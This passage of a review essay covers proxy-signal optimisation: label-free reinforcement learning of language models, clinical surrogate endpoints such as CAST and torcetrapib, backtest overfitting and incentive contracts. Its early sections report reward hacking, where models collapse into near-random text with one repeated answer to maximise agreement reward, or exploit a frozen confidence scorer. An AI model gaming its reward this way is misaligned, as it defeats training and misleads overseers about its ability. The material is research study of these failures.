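| Average right | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The average improves even though the model has almost lost the ability to solve one of the questions. If there were two 30% questions for every 60% question, the average would fall from 40% to 33%. In this idealised picture, accuracy ends at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Training raises accuracy if that share is higher than the model's initial accuracy and lowers it otherwise.

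A larger vote would not help with the 30% question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability ρ. The chance that a vote among m answers differs from the model's more common answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which soon becomes negligible as m grows. But if the more common answer is wrong, extra votes make the vote more likely to choose it. Wang and colleagues point out that developers generally can't detect this without outside information.

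### Large gains on small test sets

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, in percent, before and after training. AMC is a mathematics competition, like AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
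| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On AIME, the initial vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 37% of the questions, so under the idealised picture, accuracy should rise from 12.9% to about 37%, which is close to the actual result. Such predictions can also be too low. A smaller model trained on AMC ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial vote. Learning on one question can change the model's most common answer to another, and later votes then use the improved answers.

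Zuo and colleagues explain the success on AIME differently. Only 37% of the initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the label even when the label was also wrong. They call this a "lucky hit". But a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose the model is right 5% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 15% of the time and scatters the rest. The vote then usually picks the 15% answer, and 80% of the rewards are correct, but J is about −0.16 because only wrong answers are rewarded.

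Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, fewer than the 32.5% it solved at the second-hardest level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. Training cut this average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71.2%. The model may just have learned to finish its answers, although the results don't separate this from better reasoning.

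### Longer runs on agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the same kind of reward on larger sets of training problems and measured accuracy on separate competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak roughly matched the one reached by training with correct answers.

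On the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the highest possible reward because all the answers agree. A model that ignores the question is almost never right, so this training must have left it less accurate than it was at the start.

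He and colleagues found that such collapses are hard to avoid. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same large set, using agreement and four rewards based on confidence. They varied four settings, including the strength of the KL penalty, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

They also ran majority-vote training on seven models with settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Within 14 to 195 steps, every model reached a point where fewer than 1% of its rewards matched the ones it would have received if its answers had been graded against the correct ones. A wrong answer that earns nothing counts as a match, so a figure this low means in practice that nearly every answer was both wrong and rewarded. Any model that could solve some of the problems at the start had therefore become worse at them.

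Accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps when the training set had 128 problems or fewer, but always collapsed when it had 512 or more. A model can settle on an answer to each of 32 problems without changing much else, but with thousands of problems it is easier to learn one habit that produces agreement on all of them.

In one small-set experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were right, but the model improved on separate competition problems. The labels can't have taught it the correct answers, so the improvement must have come from a more general change, such as answering more consistently.

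An average can hide losses on individual problems, as in the two-question example. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%. Their single-attempt accuracy still stayed flat or rose. In another study they cite, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward increased.

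### Rewarding a model's own confidence

A confidence reward scores an answer by how certain the model is, so it doesn't need a vote. One version, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely, averaged over the answer. Other versions reward low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) or a high probability for the whole answer.

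In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 7,500 mathematics problems with rewards that used no correct answers. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some runs to below the starting model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

Their count of answers by Qwen2.5-3B to MATH-500 problems shows where the early gain came from:

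| Training step | Right and in the required format | Right in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

After 20 steps, the model put more of its correct answers in the required format but did not find more of them. After 40 steps, its score under the strict format rule had returned to its starting level, and it had lost 30 correct answers by the looser count. (The paper gives the final looser count as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.) Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model became overconfident in its first idea, since it used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce second thoughts.

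How the training fails depends on the confidence measure. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. This reward made answers much too short in experiments by He and colleagues. Rewarding low average entropy across an answer led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

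### Delaying the collapse

A developer needs only a few correct answers to decide when to stop training. When Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the large training set for checking, performance on this sample peaked at close to the same point in training as performance on the other tests. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse over three passes.

Fixing the labels in advance also helped. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every problem and used those votes as the labels throughout training. Training was much more stable, and the results were about as good. Giving the same answer to every question no longer earns much reward, because the labels do not change to match it.

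Freezing a confidence scorer is less reliable than fixing the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps. When the scorer changed with the model, the model did not exploit it during the 150-step run. A fixed label accepts only one answer per question, whereas a fixed scorer can give high scores to unfamiliar text.

Other methods make it harder to earn a reward from the vote or the confidence score. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a second version of the data and a reward that depends less on the current model. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) trains only on answers and groups that meet additional conditions. Both report more stable training. But without any outside information, these methods can't identify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

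### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and used rewards with no useful relation to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the change in its MATH-500 score:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Only answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

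A random reward has zero correlation with correctness. It differs from randomly reversed verdicts, which can still favour correct answers on average, and from the beneficial errors that Shang and colleagues describe, which consistently steer a model away from middling answers. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, the random rewards should produce no systematic gain and the wrong labels should produce a loss.

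The gains were mostly confined to Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* attributes much of the effect to clipping, the rule that limits changes to a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 before the rule stops training from pushing it lower. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the rule never stops training from pushing it higher. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel, and tokens that are already likely tend to become more likely. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits, so it doesn't have this advantage.

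Clipping can thus strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to correlate with better answers on these problems. The same kind of tendency ruined other models' arithmetic in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, so strengthening it does not always help.

According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, finding the bias too small to provide a learning signal. The paper reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. It also describes earlier experiments in which training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

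Even without clipping, training might bring out a skill that the model already has but does not show under the usual test conditions. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards may therefore be ability that the default prompt failed to bring out.

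The model may also have seen the test problems before this training, which is known as test contamination. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. These findings fit the weak results on AIME 2025, but they don't exclude the other explanations. A habit strengthened by clipping could also help a model recall a memorised solution.

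Whichever explanation is right, the gain from random rewards is no evidence that a weak signal contains useful information. Those rewards did not depend on the model's answers, so any improvement came from abilities the model already had or from the training procedure. A better measure of what a signal adds is its gain over a random reward on the same model. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did.

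Majority voting looks more informative by this standard, at least on some models. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points, while random rewards did little for Llama models. The comparison is rough because Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions and the two studies used different settings.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Labels from a less capable model contain information about the right answer, along with that model's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model trained on such labels would merely copy the weaker model. They wanted to simulate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

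In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023), researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model usually became more accurate than its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 after learning from a GPT-2-level model. This training included a term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers. Without that term, training on the labels recovered much less of GPT-4's ability.

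A student can surpass its teacher if the correct rule is easier for it to learn than the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for predicting numbers. They assume that the student can represent the truth, that averaging any two functions it can represent gives a third, and that training finds the function closest to the teacher's labels. With all differences measured as mean squared error,

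student's error ≤ teacher's error − difference between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student is better than the teacher because it fails to reproduce some of the teacher's labels, so a student flexible enough to copy all of the teacher's mistakes would not improve on it.

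The baseline here is the teacher. A student can outperform a weak teacher and still do worse than it did before training, for example if the student already knew the task well and the teacher's errors follow a simple, learnable pattern.

### What the helpful cases share

These rewards mostly helped models that could already do much of the task. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, right or wrong. The models that took longest to collapse under majority-vote training also gained most from training on correct answers, so the time to collapse seems to measure how much useful ability a model starts with.

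The errors were also scattered or hard to learn where agreement or a weak teacher gave useful guidance. When mistakes are scattered, the correct answer can win a vote even if most of the answers are wrong, but a single popular mistake can outvote it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how such a mistake's share of the vote grows with every round.

The gains lasted when something prevented the model from being optimized only for agreement, such as a small set of problems, fixed labels or an outside check. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that accepts a majority answer only if a formal proof supports it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not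 if they chose them at random.

Even an inaccurate outside check can help if it doesn't decide the outcome alone. The tool-verification method checks answers with a tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

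## Clinical trials and trading records

Doctors often judge a drug by a marker, such as a blood test or a heart recording, because the outcome patients care about may take years to appear. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes that outcome as how patients "feel, function, and survive". A randomised trial can test the marker along with the drug. Some patients take a drug that improves the marker, others take a placebo, and researchers count the deaths in both groups. The placebo group is the baseline because it shows what happens when nobody acts on the marker.

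### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the late 1980s, several studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of them by April 1989. No trial had yet shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested only whether a larger trial would be practical.

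The larger trial, CAST, recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to find one that suppressed the patient's extra beats, as measured by a portable recorder. Only patients for whom they found one could then be randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) covers the trial up to 30 March 1989, by which time 2,309 patients had begun the search for a drug and 1,727 of them (75%) had been randomised.

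The table shows what happened to patients on encainide, flecainide or the matching placebo over an average of 10 months. The final count comes from Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
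| Deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 figures, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. By the final count, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug.

Suppressing the extra beats did more harm than good, since patients whose extra beats were not suppressed were more likely to survive. The harm also appeared after very little optimisation. Doctors had chosen among three drugs at two doses each, whereas Gao and colleagues saw gold scores decline only after choosing among many more answers.

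The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 but continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the enrollment rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped the moricizine part early too, because of excess deaths soon after patients started the drug.

### What doctors would have seen without a placebo group

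This harm could easily have gone unnoticed in ordinary medical records. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, followed 318 patients who survived the search for a drug but did not enter the randomised stage. About 70% were left out because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats, had caused side effects, or both. Of the 318, 8.5% died or needed resuscitation after a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of 942 placebo patients. The patients left out were older and had weaker hearts, and Wyse and colleagues found no significant difference between them and similar placebo patients.

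Without a placebo group, doctors would have seen a death rate of 7.7% among patients on a drug that worked, and a rate of death or cardiac arrest of 8.5% among the patients left out. The two rates are not quite comparable, but they would hardly have caused alarm. Treatment would have looked harmless because patients' response to the drugs had separated the healthier from the sicker.

Among the trial's placebo patients, those with more extra beats were not more likely to die. Earlier studies had found a correlation between extra beats and death among heart attack survivors in general, but the trial followed only survivors whose extra beats a drug could suppress. These patients may have had little to gain from having those beats suppressed.

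The lack of a benefit cannot explain the additional deaths, so the drugs probably did direct harm. By the final count, 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo, and 17 died of other heart problems, compared with 5. Non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, but more patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* suggests that the drugs interact with ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with a non-Q-wave heart attack, a type that often leaves living muscle short of blood, but by only 1.7 in the others. If this explanation is right, a recording made on an ordinary day could not show the danger.

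The marker could also have made a good drug look useless. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

CAST covered a narrow group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reappraisal, agrees that the trial justified a strong warning against giving flecainide to patients whose hearts pump weakly after a heart attack, but argues that doctors then extended the warning to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial also changed how cardiologists test drugs. Large trials that count patient outcomes became the norm within a few years, according to a table published by the National Academies. Researchers in other fields could not afford such trials and continued to argue for markers.

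### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of failure the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the marker, and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with markers that meet several formal definitions of a good surrogate.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, proves that the paradox requires at least one of three things:

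- **A direct harmful effect.** The treatment harms patients by some path that bypasses the marker, as the CAST drugs probably did. This is an error concentrated on bad options, like the harmful answers in the earlier three-type example.
- **Confounding.** Something else affects both the marker and the outcome. A damaged heart may cause extra beats and also raise the risk of death, and stopping the beats does not repair the damage. Confounding can even hide the fact that improving the marker is harmful in itself.
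- **Different people.** The treatment improves the marker in some patients, but the marker matters more in others. Suppose that a treatment raises the marker by 10 points in half of patients and lowers it by 4 in the rest. Each point is worth 0.1 units of health to the first half and 1 unit to the second. The average marker rises by 3 points, and a higher marker is good for everyone, but average health falls by 1.5 units.

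Three conditions together rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes them from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. Let S₁ be a patient's marker with the treatment and S₀ the marker without it, with higher values being better. Let g₁(s) be the chance of a good outcome among treated patients whose marker is s, and g₀(s) the same chance among untreated patients. The conditions are:

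1. g₁(s) and g₀(s) rise with s.
2. For every level s, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated ones to have a marker above s.
3. At every level s, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones, so g₁(s) ≥ g₀(s).

It follows that

E[g₁(S₁)] ≥ E[g₀(S₁)] ≥ E[g₀(S₀)]

The first step uses condition 3, and the second uses conditions 1 and 2. The left side is the overall chance of a good outcome with treatment, and the right side is the chance without it.

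A developer can check the second condition by measuring the marker, and perhaps the first from older studies. But checking the third requires outcomes under the new treatment, and the marker was meant to avoid the wait for those outcomes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment that fails to meet one of them may still help.

### Torcetrapib and the two kinds of cholesterol

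People with high levels of HDL, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and cut LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%. In the ILLUMINATE trial (2007), 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk took a standard statin, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. The researchers stopped the trial early because patients on torcetrapib were dying at a 58% higher rate than the others (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). Patients on torcetrapib also had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. Although torcetrapib improved both markers, adding it to the statin did more harm than good.

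Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, attribute the harm to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure and changes in hormones. They also appeared in animals that lack CETP, where blocking the protein cannot have caused them. However, the original trial's investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP caused some of the harm.

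*High-Density Lipoprotein* objects that side effects would have had to cause the extra deaths and also cancel the expected benefits of both cholesterol changes. This objection is serious only if raising HDL protects the heart, and the evidence suggests it doesn't. Dalcetrapib, a related drug, raised HDL but hardly changed LDL. In a trial with 15,871 patients, it had no significant effect on heart attacks, strokes or deaths. Gene variants that affect only HDL also show no link to heart disease. Testing dalcetrapib wasted effort but did no net harm, apart from keeping patients and researchers from whatever they could have done instead.

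LDL has been a much better marker. Statins and several other kinds of drug lower it in different ways, and the fall in heart disease is proportional to the fall in LDL. Inherited gene variants that lower LDL follow the same pattern. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that risk falls by about 22% for each millimole per litre (mmol/L) reduction in LDL.

A comparison across trials is stronger evidence than a correlation between patients because it compares treatments, and a doctor who uses the marker has to choose a treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* emphasises this comparison and adds that a marker should ideally lie on the causal path from treatment to outcome. LDL is on that path because it contributes to the deposits that block arteries.

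Anacetrapib, another drug that blocks CETP, offers a rough test of the 22% rule. Over about four years, 10.8% of patients on anacetrapib had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo, a relative reduction of 9%. A precise measurement in 2,000 patients gave an LDL difference of 0.3 mmol/L, which predicts a reduction of about 7%. The usual laboratory test gave 0.7 mmol/L, which would predict 16%, so the rule fits well only with the more precise figure. Staff of NewAmsterdam Pharma, which is developing a newer CETP blocker that lowers LDL more strongly, co-wrote the review.

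Even a marker with this record can fail for a particular drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.57 mmol/L, which should have reduced cardiovascular events by around 13%. Events rose by 25% instead, so the drug's other effects would have had to raise the rate by about 44%. There was a warning in another well-established marker, blood pressure, which rose by an average of 5.4 points in the large trial and had already risen in short early studies.

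### Choosing trading strategies by past prices

A trading strategy is a set of rules for buying and selling. Before risking money on one, a trader can run a backtest, which calculates how much the strategy would have earned on past prices. A backtest takes seconds, while a test on future prices takes months or years. A trader can therefore backtest many strategies and keep the one with the best result.

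Traders often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. Even if every strategy is worthless, with a true ratio of zero, some will have done well on past prices by luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, estimate how well the luckiest of N independent strategies will appear to do. In standard deviations, the expected maximum is approximately

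M(N) ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With y years of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1/√y from luck alone, so the best of N such strategies has an expected ratio of M(N)/√y.

Suppose a trader tests 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices. The two Z⁻¹ terms are about 2.01 and 2.40, so M(45) is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives 1.0, so the trader should expect the best strategy to seem to earn one standard deviation of return per year. With two years of data, about seven strategies are enough to produce the same result. A million strategies tested on five years of prices would produce a best ratio of about 2.2.

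The formula assumes that the strategies are independent. Variants of one strategy tend to succeed and fail together, so 45 variants inflate the best result less than 45 unrelated strategies would. Nobody can correct for the inflation without knowing how many strategies the trader tried, and Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts and academics rarely report this number.

If past luck has no effect on future returns, the chosen strategy earns zero on average. This is the optimiser's curse again. The result is disappointing, but the only expected losses are trading costs and whatever the money could have earned elsewhere.

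But when past gains influence later ones, which Bailey and colleagues call memory effects, choosing the best backtest leads to expected losses. For example, suppose a strategy's total profit tends to move halfway back to zero each year. A strategy picked at random has an average total profit of zero, so its expected gain is also zero. A trader who picks a strategy because it is up by 20% should expect it to lose 10 percentage points over the next year. The selection causes this loss because it favors the strategies that have risen furthest above their normal level.

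This result is theoretical and depends on the direction of the memory. If past gains tended to continue, the same selection would be profitable. Bailey and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be one of several reasons so many quantitative funds appear to fail, but the failures alone cannot confirm this.

### 888 strategies after their backtests

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies that users developed on Quantopian, an online platform for trading programs. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16.

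LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, summarises how well several backtest measures predicted later results. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Each measure explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results, and for annual returns the correlation was negative. Picking strategies by their past annual return would probably have done slightly worse than picking from the same 888 at random.

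That is only weak evidence of harm. The later period lasted about eight months, and all the strategies traded during the same events, so they are not 888 independent tests. In another period, the correlation might have been positive. The comparison is also with a random strategy rather than a savings account, so it cannot show whether users would have done better by not trading.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This fits the theory, but a larger shortfall need not mean a larger loss. Testing seven worthless strategies on two years of prices gives a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 by the formula above, and testing 1,000 gives about 2.3. Without memory effects, the chosen strategy is expected to earn nothing in either case, so the shortfall more than doubles only because the backtest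 looks better.

Other features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest fall from a peak, were more useful for predicting later performance. A machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation in later performance among strategies it had not seen. A portfolio chosen with this model did better in the later period than one made up of the strategies with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

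## How a fast check displaces a slower one: models and experiments on people

Even a fast check that points in the right direction can leave people worse off than the slower check or unaided judgement they would otherwise have relied on.

### Ten slow checks or ten thousand fast ones

Suppose the quality of the available options is normally distributed, and a slow check has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and a fast one 0.1. The fast check can be used to score 10,000 options in the time it takes to score 10 with the slow one. The expected gain from keeping the top scorer is the correlation times the average highest score, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

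| Method | Average highest score | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow check, correlation 0.5, 10 options | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Fast check, correlation 0.1, 10,000 options | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Fast check, correlation 0.2, 10,000 options | 3.85 | 0.77 |

Someone who switches from the slow check to the fast one loses half the gain, despite examining a thousand times as many options. Making up the loss with more speed is impractical, because with a correlation of 0.1 they would need to examine tens of trillions of options. Raising the fast check's correlation to 0.2 would be enough to match the slow check.

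The fast check is also useful here as long as the slow check makes the final choice. If the fast check picks a shortlist of 10 from the 10,000 and the slow check chooses among those, the gain is about 1.1 standard deviations, assuming their errors are independent.

### Drug screening

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) argues that drug companies have traded accuracy for speed on a huge scale. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and testing them against proteins later became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

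In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate drug's screening score and true result in patients follow a joint normal distribution. The company takes forward only candidates that score above a threshold, which it can set higher if it screens faster. Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of these candidates that would succeed. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between score and result by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. Sometimes that increase in correlation could offset even a 100-fold difference in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, faster screening barely increased the share.

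Several mediocre tests in a row screened more candidates per success than one good test. When each test passed the top tenth of candidates, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 screened 14 candidates for every success. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 screened 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 screened 70.

Adding a second test can even lower the average quality of the candidates that pass. Suppose one test correlates 0.5 with true quality, and a second correlates 0.2 with quality but 0.8 with the first test. Candidates in the top tenth on the first test are on average 0.88 standard deviations better than the average candidate. Those in the top tenth on both tests are only 0.73 better. The second test mostly repeats the errors of the first, so among candidates with the same score on the first, a higher score on the second indicates lower quality. Scannell and Bosley warn companies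 not to treat a test as valid just because it agrees with other tests.

Their explanation of the rising costs is a hypothesis. They think that the most predictive laboratory models led to successful treatments and so fell out of use, leaving companies with diseases for which only weak models exist. They also suspect that managers favoured speed because it is easy to measure, while a test's correlation with results in patients is at best an educated guess. Their mathematical model shows that a small fall in accuracy could have cancelled a large gain in speed, but nobody has measured whether accuracy fell that much. When the model used other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different.

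### Paying for the measured part of a job

A fast measure can also displace work that it doesn't capture. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers will stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests.

Their simplest proof concerns a building contractor who divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care, which the homeowner cannot. It makes these assumptions:

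- The contractor will willingly work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and does not mind how to divide them.
- An hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other.
- A job done with no care at all is worthless.

Suppose the contractor will work 8 hours a day for a fixed fee, and the value of the job is the square root of (hours of care × hours on schedule). The owner can ask for 4 hours of each, which makes the job worth 4. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour on schedule pay better than an hour of care. The contractor then stops taking care, and the job is worth nothing no matter how many extra hours the bonus brings. A penalty for speed would shift all the hours to care, which would also leave the owner worse off. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if timeliness is measured perfectly.

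The result is less extreme if the tasks are not perfect substitutes and the worker continues to do some of each. Ignoring random errors in the measure, the best reward per unit of the measured task is then

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task increases the burden of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task increases the burden of further effort on that same task. If B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2, the best reward is 0.5 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.25, and zero when the ratio is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and at −0.25 the best reward is 1.5. Test-based pay for teachers could therefore be a good idea if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think.

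The case for a zero reward also no longer holds if people will do nothing without a bonus, or if the employer can check the unmeasured task in some other way. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that, where possible, employers give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else.

Some real contracts fit the theory. Bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. These patterns are only suggestive. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

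### Measures that distort

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the random error in the measure, and its distortion, which is the extent to which it rewards the wrong mix of actions. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) sets out the mathematics of Baker's approach.

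Let dᵢ be the value of a unit of effort on task i, and yᵢ the amount by which that effort raises the measure. If the cost of effort is half the sum of its squares, a worker who earns s for each unit of the measure puts effort s·yᵢ into each task. Writing d·y for the sum of dᵢyᵢ over all tasks, the net value is

s(d·y) − ½s²(y·y)

The best rate of pay is (d·y)/(y·y). Without random error, this rate achieves a share (d·y)²/((d·d)(y·y)) of the highest possible net value. That share is the squared cosine of the angle between d and y, so it is 1 when the measure rewards exactly the right mix of tasks and 0 when d·y is zero.

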